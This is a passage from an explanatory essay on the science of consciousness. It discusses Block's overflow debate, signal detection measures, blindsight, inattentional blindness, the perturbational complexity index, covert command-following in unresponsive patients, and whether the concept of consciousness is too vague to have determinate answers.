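The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who developed global workspace theory into a theory of brain networks, thinks the subjects mistake what they could see for what they do see. They know they can become conscious of any letter by attending to it, so they have the impression of being conscious of them all. Block calls this supposed mistake the "refrigerator light illusion", since someone might think the light in a fridge is always on because it is on whenever he looks.

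In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), the psychologist Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett set out this reading in more detail. They argue that subjects are at first conscious of the few letters they attend to. Subjects are also conscious that there are other letters, whose identities they do not know but their brains briefly store unconsciously. The tone then directs attention to one row before the storage fades, and subjects become conscious of its letters only at that point. This account predicts Sperling's numbers just as well as Block's does.

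Cohen and Dennett add evidence that people overestimate how much they see. When experimenters unexpectedly put made-up characters among the letters in a display like Sperling's, subjects still claimed to have seen only letters. In reading experiments that tracked people's eyes, readers did not notice when strings of Xs replaced the words they weren't looking at. Cohen and Dennett think that people spread some attention thinly over the parts of a scene outside the centre of attention, and so get a coarse impression of them rather than seeing nothing there. People can report this impression, so it is not an example of experience without access.

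Block replies that people say they see the whole display even when nobody asks them to name any letter, which is odd if the impression comes from noticing how easily they can answer. Mistakes of judgement usually go away once someone explains them, but Block doubts that the display looks any different to people who agree with Dehaene. He adds that someone can see an object and fail to notice that it has changed, because noticing a change requires a comparison. Two of the psychologists who pioneered "change blindness" experiments now accept that these do not show that people take in only sparse detail.

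Block also cites an experiment by Loftus and colleagues that did not use cues. They flashed twelve dots in a grid of 25 squares, then another twelve, and asked which square had stayed empty. Subjects' accuracy correlated almost perfectly with how much they reported the two flashes looking like one complete grid. This is good evidence that people can reliably report how a display looked. But the subjects were judging whether a pattern looked complete, which is easier than experiencing a dozen different shapes.

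The made-up characters are a harder problem for Block. If he says that subjects experienced the odd shapes without classifying them, he must accept that they were wrong to say they saw only letters. Yet he relies on their testimony to show that they experienced so many shapes in the first place. The alternative reading, that the cue retrieves letters from unconscious storage, explains the same numbers and requires less trust in what people say about things they barely attended to. It is at least as plausible as Block's, though no experiment of this kind has ruled his out.

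### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett argue that no experiment could support the claim that experience can occur without access. They imagine that surgeons isolate the areas of a patient's brain that process colour. These areas behave exactly as before, but they can no longer send signals to the parts of the brain responsible for attention, memory, decisions and speech. The rest of the patient's vision is intact. The patient recognises a red apple as an apple but denies seeing any colour. If red used to agitate the patient, it no longer does, because even a vague feeling of tension would mean that the colour areas were still affecting the rest of the mind.

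Some theories hold that the right kind of activity in the visual areas is enough for an experience of colour. These theories imply that the patient is experiencing red and cannot tell. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against such a theory if the patient's sincere denial does not. They conclude that theories separating experience from function are unfalsifiable and therefore outside science. They would still count a completely paralysed person as conscious, because the functions they have in mind include attending to what people say and remembering it, which require no outward behaviour.

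Phillips's *In defense of a distinction* answers that Block doesn't need the much stronger claim that experience could occur without any possible influence on behaviour. This is right about the overflow argument, because the letters that Sperling's subjects could not all report could still be picked out by a tone, and they affected what the subjects said next. So Block could agree with Cohen and Dennett about the isolated colour areas and still hold that experience overflows working memory. He also thinks that experience requires background activity elsewhere in the brain, probably including connections to the brain stem, and says he has never heard anyone claim that a piece of visual cortex kept alive in a bottle would have experiences.

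The thought experiment does count against the bolder view that the isolated areas would have experiences, but it shows only that there could be no direct evidence of them. The patient would deny seeing red whether there was no experience of red or there was one that could not reach the areas responsible for speech. Cohen and Dennett call the patient "simply colorblind", but the denial supports this conclusion only if experience requires access, which is what they set out to show. Their view is simpler, though, because it doesn't need to suppose that people have experiences they don't know about.

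### The methodological puzzle

Block describes a real patient who raises a similar question. Because of brain damage, the patient, known as G.K., could not identify an object on his left when there was another on his right. When experimenters showed him a face on each side, he said that he saw nothing on the left. Yet a part of his brain that responds strongly to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing the face. He may have experienced the face without knowing it, or that activity may produce an experience only together with activity elsewhere in the brain, which was missing. He would say that he saw no face in either case.

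Researchers could find out what happens in the brain when people are certain that they are having an experience, and then look for the same activity in G.K. But people who are certain of an experience also have access to it, so their brains show both the activity that produces experience and the activity that gives access. Researchers must decide whether the access activity is part of what produces the experience. If it is, G.K. did not experience the face; otherwise, he may have. They seem to need an answer to this question before they can begin to investigate it. Block calls this the *methodological puzzle*. He points out that defining "conscious" would not solve it, because one could still ask whether what it is like to have an experience depends on the processes that let us report it.

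The puzzle arises because some people think that access is part of experience. Nobody thinks that our knowledge of water is part of what water is, so physicists can infer what water is like even in places too distant for any signal to reach us. Block replies that the belief that access is part of experience should be open to revision like any other, and that researchers should choose whichever overall theory makes the best sense of all the evidence. Scientists estimate measurement error in this way, even though they have only other measurements to go on.

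Block's own proposal combines the overflow argument with findings about the brain. The front of the brain controls working memory and limits how much it can hold. The visual areas at the back can sustain several strong patterns of activity at once, including some that lose the competition to enter working memory. If these losing patterns produce experiences, they explain how people can experience more than they can report. Block thinks this fit between psychology and neuroscience is a reason to believe that the machinery of access is not part of experience.

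The strength of the fit depends on the evidence for overflow. Dehaene and his colleagues accept that the losing patterns exist, but call them "preconscious". They treat these patterns as unconscious storage from which a cue retrieves letters, which explains Sperling's results equally well. Block is right that we can't call the patterns unconscious merely because nobody can report them. But the patterns are a reason to separate experience from access only if we already believe that people experience all the letters.

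Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, hope to end the dispute by treating Block's two types of consciousness as two necessary conditions for a single type. On their view, a state is conscious only if its content is of a kind that can be experienced and the rest of the system has access to it. Theories about sensory areas would then explain the content, and theories about the workspace would explain the access. But as Phillips objects, this makes access necessary by definition, when the dispute is about whether it is necessary. Anyone who adopted the new vocabulary would still need a way to ask whether people can have experiences without access.

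### No-report experiments

A person who has to report a stimulus must hold it in mind and decide how to answer. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) acknowledged that reporting may add processes like these that are not needed for the experience. No-report experiments try to remove them.

The experimenters first establish, by asking, that people reliably see a stimulus under some conditions and miss it under others. They then show it to people who do not have to report it, either because they are only watching or because their task concerns something else on the screen. Because these people can easily say what they see whenever someone asks, *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting* argues that they still see the stimulus. The experimenters then compare brain activity with and without reports. Activity that produces the experience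 should be present both times, and activity that disappears without reports was probably due to the reporting.

Experimenters can sometimes follow a person's experience more closely by watching their eyes. If one eye receives a pattern drifting left and the other a pattern drifting right, people tend to see one pattern for a few seconds and then the other, and their eyes involuntarily follow the one they are seeing. Once researchers have checked these movements against button presses, they can rely on the eye movements alone.

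The clearest result concerns the P3b, a wave of electrical activity that scalp electrodes pick up about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus. Many researchers took it for a sign of consciousness, but it disappears when people see a stimulus and don't have to report it. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, asked whether people who have nothing to report pay less attention and therefore see less clearly. These people did see less clearly, but a second experiment showed that this did not affect the size of the P3b. The wave therefore seems to reflect what people do with an experience after they have it.

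The results for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, are more mixed. According to Mudrik and colleagues, its activity is usually much weaker when people don't have to report what they see, while activity in the sensory areas hardly changes. This is a problem for versions of global workspace theory that tie consciousness to activity across much of the brain. But most of the studies still find that some smaller prefrontal regions respond differently depending on whether people see the stimulus. Mudrik and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that sensory areas are sufficient for experience.

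That conclusion is premature, because people in these experiments still have access to what they see. Block's definition requires only that a content be poised for use, and someone quietly watching a screen could describe what they see at any moment and may well be thinking about it. *Isolating neural correlates* assumes that its subjects had conscious access to the stimuli they did not report, and claims only to have removed access *for report*. The remaining prefrontal activity could therefore reflect access rather than experience. No-report experiments also rely on reports to establish what people see in the first place, so they do not avoid the methodological puzzle.

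### What would settle the dispute

Block thinks that visual experience depends on recurrent activity, in which higher and lower visual areas send signals back and forth. He predicts that researchers will find this activity for the letters that Sperling's subjects saw but could not report. If G.K.'s brain showed it too, Block would count that as evidence that G.K. experienced a face he could not know about. Finding no recurrent activity for the unreported letters would count against Block's view. So would training that made the impression of seeing all the letters go away, since he relies on its persistence as evidence that it is not an illusion.

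Cohen and Dennett would not accept recurrent activity as evidence of experience without access, because it could be an unconscious process. They want researchers to propose which functions, such as attention and working memory, combine to make a state conscious, and then test those proposals. But it is hard to see what they would accept as evidence that experience can occur without any of these functions. If a person reported such an experience, Cohen and Dennett would take the report as proof of access. Their general claim that experience requires function is therefore as hard to refute as the theories they reject. Specific proposals about which brain activity makes a state conscious are easier to test, and the one about the P3b has already failed.

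## Operational definitions and how consciousness is measured

Researchers could test the proposal about the P3b because they had a rule for deciding when a person had seen something. Such a rule is an *operational definition*, which defines a term by the procedure for detecting or measuring it. Clinics use one to map a patient's field of vision. Small spots of light appear in different places, and the patient is told to press a button on seeing one. In this test, "the patient saw the light" means that the light came on and the patient pressed the button. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* points out that the instruction to press on "seeing" a light still presupposes that the patient knows what conscious seeing is.

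The physicist Percy Bridgman, who popularised operational definitions in 1927, held that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to apply it. On this strict view, if a test defines seeing as pressing a button, then pressing the button is seeing. The test cannot make a mistake, and a clinic that asks patients to say "now" instead is measuring something else. A less strict researcher treats the button press as evidence of an experience that might also occur without it. The test can then be wrong, so the researcher needs some way to find its errors.

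Psychologists wanted operational definitions because introspection had failed to produce laws of mental life. Laboratories that disagree about the nature of awareness can still agree on how often a volunteer pressed a button. According to Irvine's thesis *Consciousness Science: A Science of What?* (2011), many psychologists avoided studying consciousness even in the 1960s, when they had returned to studying mental processes, because they could not identify it with any clear function or computation.

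### Four ways of asking

The simplest measure is to ask people whether they saw something, yes or no. Irvine describes how, in 1898, Boris Sidis showed people printed characters from far enough away that they said they saw only a faint spot. They still did better than chance when they had to tell the characters apart.

*Confidence ratings* record how sure people are of an answer. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow made a weight on a person's finger slightly heavier or lighter, then asked the person to say which and to rate their confidence on a four-point scale. Even when people reported no confidence, they were right more often than chance. Peirce and Jastrow assumed that someone with no confidence was not conscious of the change. But a person can feel a change and be unsure which way it went, or feel nothing and still be confident in a guess.

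*Awareness scales* let people rate the experience itself by degree. The Perceptual Awareness Scale has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. Someone who would answer "no" to a yes/no question may choose "a brief glimpse" on this scale.

In a *forced-choice* test, people answer a question about the stimulus, not about their experience of it. For example, they have to say whether a light was on the left or the right, even if they think they are guessing. A score reliably above 50% shows that they took in some information about the light.

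Psychologists call the forced-choice test an objective measure and the other three subjective. Researchers who treat a "no" answer as proof that there was no experience will find unconscious perception almost everywhere, as Sidis did. Treating a good forced-choice score as proof of experience rules out unconscious perception by definition.

### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* separates two things that a yes/no answer combines: how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise, and how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. For example, a radar operator watching for bombers always sees some noise on the screen. In wartime, the operator may report every smudge because missing a raid would be disastrous. In peacetime, the same operator, with the same ability to tell bombers from noise, may report only the clearest blips to avoid false alarms.

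Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, set out the calculation. A hit is a "yes" when the stimulus was there, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it was not. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate, then

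sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Suppose two observers watch for a faint flash and say whether they saw it. An observer with a criterion of zero favors neither "yes" nor "no", and one with a positive criterion is reluctant to say "yes".

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0 |
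| B | 50% | 2.3% | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose two observers, A and B, are equally good at telling a flash from no flash. Signal detection theory predicts that each would be right about 92% of the time if asked which of two places the flash appeared in. Yet A reports seeing 84 out of 100 flashes, and B reports seeing only 50. A researcher who defines awareness as saying "I saw it" would conclude that B perceives many more flashes unconsciously, but B may only be more cautious about saying yes.

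Irvine gives an example from the 1940s, when experimenters briefly flashed neutral and obscene words to participants. Participants were worse at reading back the obscene words, and psychologists inferred that participants perceived these words unconsciously and then repressed them. Signal detection theorists later suggested that participants took in both kinds equally well but wanted to be very sure before they said an obscenity to an experimenter.

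But the theory does not show what A and B experience. B may see the same faint flashes as A but not report them. Or B may report every flash B sees, but need stronger evidence than A to see one. Either way, the hits and false alarms would be the same. Nor can d′ by itself measure experience, because it applies to anything that detects signals, including a smoke alarm.

### Blindsight

Blindsight, from which Block built his imaginary superblindsighter, was the main evidence that people can perceive a great deal without any experience. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments by Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues on a patient known as DB. DB was only slightly accurate when he had to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed in his blind field. He did much better when he reached for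 the place with a finger, especially with larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

But *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* explains that researchers typically measure awareness with yes/no questions, so a very cautious patient could appear to have blindsight. Observer B, whose eyes and brain are normal, would show a mild version of the same pattern. A fairer comparison would use d′ for both the yes/no questions and the forced-choice test.

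Some findings suggest that caution is at least part of the explanation. *The nature of blindsight* reports that some patients do better when they have to say whether they are "aware" of a signal than when they have to say whether they "see" it. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first reproduced the typical signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, but in a third experiment they found evidence that GR had conscious but severely degraded vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, also used the Perceptual Awareness Scale and found that the conclusion about their patient, SL, depended on how they asked her about her experience.

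These are studies of single patients, and people may choose "a brief glimpse" on the scale when they have only a hunch. The philosopher Ian Phillips nevertheless argues that blindsight in general is degraded conscious vision, which patients fail to report because their criterion for reporting it is so high. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau disagree. McKilliam (2025) explains in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that Michel relies on two principles. The first is that people who can respond meaningfully to a stimulus are more likely to be conscious of it, and the second is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. The two principles conflict in blindsight, because patients respond to stimuli they deny seeing. Michel trusts their denials here, while Phillips trusts their performance, and more data of the same kind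 may not resolve the disagreement.

### Inattentional blindness

People with normal vision can also miss something obvious while concentrating on something else. In one experiment, about half the viewers who were counting basketball passes didn't notice a woman in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Many researchers infer from such results that awareness requires attention, and some cite this as support for global workspace theory. The inference assumes that viewers who reported not noticing the gorilla had no awareness of it at all.

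Nartker and colleagues, who include Phillips, tested this assumption in five experiments with over 25,000 people. They needed so many because each person could be surprised only once, which gave one useful trial per person. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these "non-noticers" then had to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% got it right.

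In a later experiment, people who reported noticing nothing also said how sure they were. The 204 who were highly confident still did better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34, or about 60% correct.

The researchers also asked the usual question to people who were shown no extra object, which gave them a false-alarm rate. In the largest experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of the screen while an orange or green shape crossed it for five seconds. About 71% of those shown the shape said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of those not shown it. This gives a d′ of 2.01, almost the same as for A and B. The criterion is 0.45, about halfway between theirs, which means that people as a group were reluctant to say yes.

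The non-noticers showed little sensitivity to the moving shape. Their d′ was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form, which correspond to about 52% and 55% correct, and they did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on. Group results also do not show what any one person perceived. If just over a quarter of the non-noticers in the first experiment knew where the line had been and the rest guessed, the group would also score about 64%. Nartker and colleagues acknowledge that they are analysing a "super subject" assembled from many people. They add that a wrong answer does not prove that someone saw nothing, since people also forget, press the wrong button or see the object but not the feature in question.

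The experiments are good evidence that people who say "no" have, as a group, taken in something about the stimulus. It is harder to say whether they experienced what they took in. Nartker and colleagues grant that their results could reflect unconscious perception of the kind that many researchers see in blindsight. They think it more likely that the non-noticers had some degraded experience, because they regard a deliberate judgement about a stimulus as evidence of consciousness unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. Someone who accepts the usual view of blindsight already has a reason to doubt that such judgements show consciousness. Conclusions about inattentional blindness therefore depend partly on whether one thinks blindsight patients like DB experience the stimuli they judge.

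### The perturbational complexity index

The measures described so far all need someone able and willing to answer. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced a measure that requires nothing from the person. The researchers, who included Tononi, started from the idea, close to integrated information theory, that many areas of a conscious brain should influence one another without all doing the same thing. Existing measures of this combination worked only for simple simulated systems or under very restrictive assumptions, so the researchers looked for a practical sign of it.

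To calculate the *perturbational complexity index*, researchers use a magnetic coil held against the scalp to send a brief pulse into the cortex. Electrodes record the brain's response for the next 300 milliseconds. After many pulses, a computer averages the recordings, estimates which parts of the cortex responded significantly and when, and turns the result into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It then compresses the grid, much as a zip program would compress a file. A repetitive grid shrinks much more than an intricate one. The index measures the compressed size, adjusted for how much of the grid was active.

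A score can be low because the pulse affects only the area under the coil or because it sets off the same monotonous wave everywhere. Both happened in a volunteer who scored 0.51 when awake. In dreamless sleep, a pulse of the same strength had only a local effect, and the score fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse produced a response across much of the cortex, but the score was still only 0.23.

The index ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in 32 healthy people who were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in those who were in dreamless sleep or under one of three anaesthetics. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. Two patients who could communicate only by moving their eyes scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Six patients in a vegetative state, who were awake at times but showed no sign of awareness, scored between 0.19 and 0.31.

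Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then looked for the cutoff that best separated conscious from unconscious states. They measured 150 people in various states who could later report whether they had been conscious. The best cutoff, which *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* gives as 0.31, made no errors. This result somewhat overstates the index's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cutoff to fit the same people.

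The results for other patients are a better test. Casarotto and colleagues applied the cutoff to 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show limited but definite signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The index classed 94.7% of them as conscious. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found a similar figure, 92%, in a small group of new patients. Some other brain signals do much worse. *Illuminating consciousness* notes that synchronised gamma waves, once a leading candidate marker of consciousness, can continue during anaesthesia and dreamless sleep, and that the P300, the family of brain waves that includes the P3b, has appeared in comatose patients.

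The index has technical problems too. It may be inaccurate if the pulse goes into damaged cortex. The coil also clicks loudly and stimulates the scalp, and the brain responds to these sensations as well as to the pulse. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international expert group, playing noise into the ears and putting foam under the coil reduce these responses, but no laboratory has blocked the sensations completely.

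Casarotto and colleagues also measured 43 patients in a vegetative state, and nine of them scored as high as conscious people. The researchers concluded that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that they cannot express.

### Patients who follow commands in a scanner

*Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes how some unresponsive patients can show that they understand what people say to them. A doctor asks the patient to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine visiting their home, while a scanner records blood flow in the brain. Healthy people's brains respond differently to the two requests. If the patient's brain does the same, the patient has probably followed the instructions. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, can serve the same purpose at the bedside. The first large study found such responses in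 about 10% of patients in a vegetative state.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 patients from six centres in several countries. Their operational definition of *cognitive motor dissociation* covers patients who neither follow commands nor speak intelligibly in a standard bedside examination but respond to commands in at least one scanner or EEG task. Of the 241 patients who did not respond at the bedside, 60 (25%) met this definition.

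*Can she hear me?* applies a rate of up to one in four to unresponsive patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. But in the study by Bodien and colleagues, just over half of the 60 were minimally conscious and already showed some sign of awareness at the bedside. The published percentages imply a rate of one in five for patients in a coma or vegetative state, or about 28 of roughly 140. The rate also varied from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patients.

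The study also included 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside, but only 43 of them (38%) passed a scanner or EEG test. Even among healthy volunteers, success rates in the centres' earlier trials ranged from 70% to 100%. The tasks require several minutes of sustained attention, and the analysis uses a strict threshold to avoid false positives. Passing is therefore strong evidence that a patient can understand and follow instructions, but failing is only weak evidence that a patient can't.

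The scanner and EEG results agreed barely more than expected by chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the two techniques measure different things.

Command-following in a scanner is a new kind of report, in which the patient sends a deliberate signal without moving. This makes it persuasive, because patients who can imagine tennis on request for several minutes closely resemble people whose consciousness nobody doubts. But because it is a report, it detects access consciousness, and researchers must infer experience from that. It will miss any patient who has experiences but cannot understand language or concentrate for long enough.

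### Circularity

The complexity index does not depend on a patient's understanding or effort, so it might detect consciousness in patients whom the scanner tests miss. But researchers had to validate it on people who could say whether they had been conscious before applying it to people who cannot. This raises Block's methodological puzzle, because high complexity might correlate only with the ability to report an experience.

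Other measures face the same difficulty. In a group of 17 patients, *Thermodynamics of consciousness* found that the index perfectly separated those who responded at the bedside from those who did not. This is reassuring, but doctors would learn nothing new from an index that always agreed with the bedside examination. The index is useful when it disagrees, as it did for Casarotto's nine patients, although there is then no independent way to check it.

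Researchers can partly avoid the problem by asking people about their experiences after they wake up. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* compares volunteers who became unresponsive under xenon, propofol or ketamine. Only those given ketamine reported experiences when they woke up. In a similar study, *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, researchers sedated men until they stopped responding to spoken sentences, then roused them and immediately asked whether they had been dreaming. Such reports show that a person can be conscious while unresponsive. They are weaker evidence that someone was unconscious, because a person who forgot an experience would give the same answer as a person who had none.

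A strict operationalist would deny that there is a circle, since "conscious" could just mean "scores above 0.31". But a family who wants to know whether a patient feels anything would then be told only how compressible the patient's brain response is. The strict view would also imply that the scanner and EEG tests define two different kinds of consciousness, and that very few patients would have both except by coincidence.

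McKilliam doubts that researchers can choose a measure by first finding the right theory, because the experiments that could decide between theories are often the ones in which it is uncertain whether anyone is conscious. Supporters of each theory will then tend to interpret the results in light of their own theory. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) makes a similar complaint, contrasting the field with nuclear physics, where researchers have incompatible models of the atomic nucleus but agree on what to measure and how.

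### The thermometer analogy

The history of temperature suggests that a science can begin with an unreliable measure and improve it. People first judged temperature by touch. According to McKilliam, experimenters then noticed that things that felt hotter made a fluid expand more. The best explanation was that a single property caused both the sensation and the expansion. This let them use the fluid to measure things they couldn't judge by touch, such as boiling water, and eventually to correct touch. If a hand and a working thermometer disagree, the hand is probably mistaken.

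The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Each stage builds on the one before and may correct it, but none provides a secure foundation. The concept of temperature changed along with the instruments. It no longer meant just what a hand could feel, and scientists learned to distinguish it from heat, which the Florentine experimenters in Block's example had not done. A strict operationalist would have trouble describing this as progress, because if "temperature" meant only how things feel, a thermometer could not correct the sense of touch.

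Consciousness researchers could similarly start with people whose reports nobody doubts and look for abilities that are present when these people report an experience and absent when they do not. McKilliam's examples include overriding an automatic response, combining sight and sound in certain ways, and quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If these abilities appear and disappear together, a single kind of processing may produce both the abilities and the experience. The cluster could then serve as evidence of experience in those who cannot report it, including some animals.

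A measure based on reports could also correct reports. Most people say they can picture things in their minds. When they do, their pupils change size, and what they picture influences which of two competing images they see first. They also react to frightening stories with more fear than people who say they have no mental images. If someone claimed to have vivid images but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that the claim is wrong. This answers the objection that such a measure can never show that a report is mistaken.

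The analogy is weakest in the assumption that there is one thing to find. The experimenters were lucky that their different ways of measuring temperature led to a single property. Consciousness has several candidates, such as the availability of information throughout the brain, the monitoring of one's own states, and the processing of sensory detail. McKilliam compares the difficulty to Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero, which starts with a guess and improves it at each step. If the curve crosses zero only once, a bad first guess usually does little harm. If it crosses twice, two people who start in different places may arrive at different answers, even though each answer is precise.

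The dispute about blindsight shows how this could happen. Researchers who give more weight to reports may end up with a measure of availability or self-monitoring, and will say that DB did not see the lights he pointed to. Those who give more weight to forced-choice performance may end up with a measure of sensory processing, and will say that he did. Each group could keep refining its measure without discovering a mistake. Irvine concludes from such mismatches that scientists should drop the concept of consciousness. McKilliam is more hopeful and suggests that researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting with people's own judgements.

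For now, the analogy supports some uses of these measures better than others. Casarotto's nine patients have human brains, and the complexity index has correctly classified people who were asleep, under anaesthetic or almost completely paralysed. That is a good reason to take a high score seriously, although injury may have broken the usual link between complexity and experience. The inference is less secure for brains unlike ours, and for things without a brain there is no widely accepted starting point. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth list a general test for consciousness among the things the field has yet to develop.

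## Whether the concept is too vague to have true answers

A general test for consciousness would need something definite to detect, and Anthis (2022) argues in *Consciousness Semanticism* that there is nothing definite to find. On his view, a scientist who knew every fact about a rabbit still could not say whether it was conscious, because nobody has defined the word precisely enough for the question to have a true answer. He calls this view *semanticism* and counts it as a form of eliminativism, although he is happy for people to keep using the word "consciousness" for now.

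### Anthis's argument

Anthis thinks that philosophers have mostly argued about the hard problem by trading intuitions and analogies. He offers a formal argument instead.

1. People define consciousness with phrases such as "what it is like", or by pointing to examples, and they ask questions such as "Is this computer program conscious?"
2. These definitions are imprecise. They do not sort all possible beings into conscious and non-conscious ones.
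3. The questions imply precision, because they assume that there is a correct answer for any given being.
4. So the definitions do not fit the way people use the word.
5. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could sort things by whether, and to what extent, they have it.
6. Nobody could sort things in this way by an imprecisely defined property. Therefore consciousness does not exist.

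To support the second premise, Anthis imagines that engineers build a sophisticated AI and understand every detail of how it works. He asks what they would check for to find out whether it was conscious, and thinks the usual definitions give them no answer. Doubtful cases also arise within a single mind, such as whether a person's sense of balance is a conscious experience.

When the woman at the kerb attends to her terror, she is pointing to her own experience. Anthis calls this "consciousness-as-self-reference" and accepts that it may be beyond doubt. He denies the existence of "consciousness-as-property", a feature that other beings either have or lack. The woman can point to her own case, but she can't learn from introspection what else belongs in the same category, so she can't use it to determine whether the rabbit is conscious or, according to Anthis, whether another person is.

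### The standard for existence

Anthis states the fifth premise in two ways. When he first defines existence, he requires only that an all-knowing being could sort "the vast majority" of things, but in the argument itself he requires that it could sort all of them. He says the argument works either way, but the choice matters a great deal.

If the test covers all things, very few concepts pass it. No amount of knowledge would show whether a man with thinning hair is bald, whether a virus is alive, or whether Mount Davidson, at 282 metres, is a mountain. Anthis accepts that baldness, life, wetness and brightness do not exist in his sense either. But then "consciousness does not exist" means little more than that the word has unclear cases. Many men are definitely bald, and the rabbit might be definitely conscious in the same way.

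Baldness passes the weaker test because most things are clearly bald or clearly not. Consciousness would also pass if only a small minority of cases were doubtful. To show that it fails, Anthis needs the much bolder claim he makes in explaining his fourth step, that even an all-knowing being could not classify anything as conscious or not, except perhaps itself. The word's vagueness in borderline cases does not establish this. He would have to show that the definitions give no guidance in other cases either.

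Anthis says that readers who reject his definition of existence may take him to be asking whether consciousness is "vaguer than we make it out to be". That claim is more modest and more plausible. He has no objection to people using "conscious" for a loose cluster of cases, as they use "bright", but he mainly disputes the assumption that researchers could *discover* which beings are conscious.

### Whether examples can fix a meaning

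Anthis compares definitions by example to a game with an invented word. Someone draws circles, triangles and squiggles, points to one and says, "That is a baltad." Nobody can tell which of the other shapes are baltads. More examples would let people guess, but if the speaker has no definition in mind, there is no correct answer.

People learned the word "gold" from samples too, long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, points out that in 1500 people had poor and partly mistaken concepts of gold, planets and life, yet these concepts picked out real things. Anthis, also using gold as an example, holds that nobody could discover whether a lump of metal was gold until people had decided exactly what gold was. But a merchant in 1500 who paid for gold and got gilded lead had been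 cheated, even if nobody could define gold, because the lead lacked the nature that the samples of gold shared. Baltads differ from gold because the speaker never meant to pick out anything that the shapes had in common. The lack of a definition therefore doesn't show whether consciousness is more like gold or more like baltads.

Pointing has limits, though. Brown and Papineau imagine someone who holds up a shoe and says "that". The listener cannot tell whether the word means this one object, this style of shoe, shoes in general or leather. Schwitzgebel's negative examples, such as the growth of fingernails, help rule out wrong guesses about consciousness. But all his examples come from humans, so they cannot separate two properties that always occur together in humans.

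### Papineau on the octopus

David Papineau had based an argument on this. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he assumes that materialism is true and asks how researchers could find out which material property pain is. They would look for something that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever people deny it. Suppose they found a certain physical process in neurons. The same people would also share something more abstract, the pattern of causes and effects that this process carries out. No study of ordinary people could show which of the two is pain.

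Papineau then imagines a "silicon doppelganger" that is organised just like a person but made of different stuff. When someone pricks it, it feels pain if pain is the pattern of organisation, but not if pain is the process in neurons. Its organisation guarantees that it will say "I am in pain" in either case, so asking it can't settle the question.

Papineau thinks there is no fact about whether the doppelganger is in pain, and says that not even God could tell. His reason is that people formed their concept of pain from human cases and never had reason to choose between the two properties. He borrows an example from Block about a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. When a petroleum product arrived that looked and worked the same, nothing in earlier usage settled whether the word applied to it.

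He says the same about consciousness as a whole. The candidates include thoughts about one's own mental states and simpler forms of attention. The choice between them matters for rabbits, which have neurons and attend to things but may have no thoughts about their own minds. If nothing settles which candidate "conscious" refers to, the question of whether a rabbit is conscious may have no true answer.

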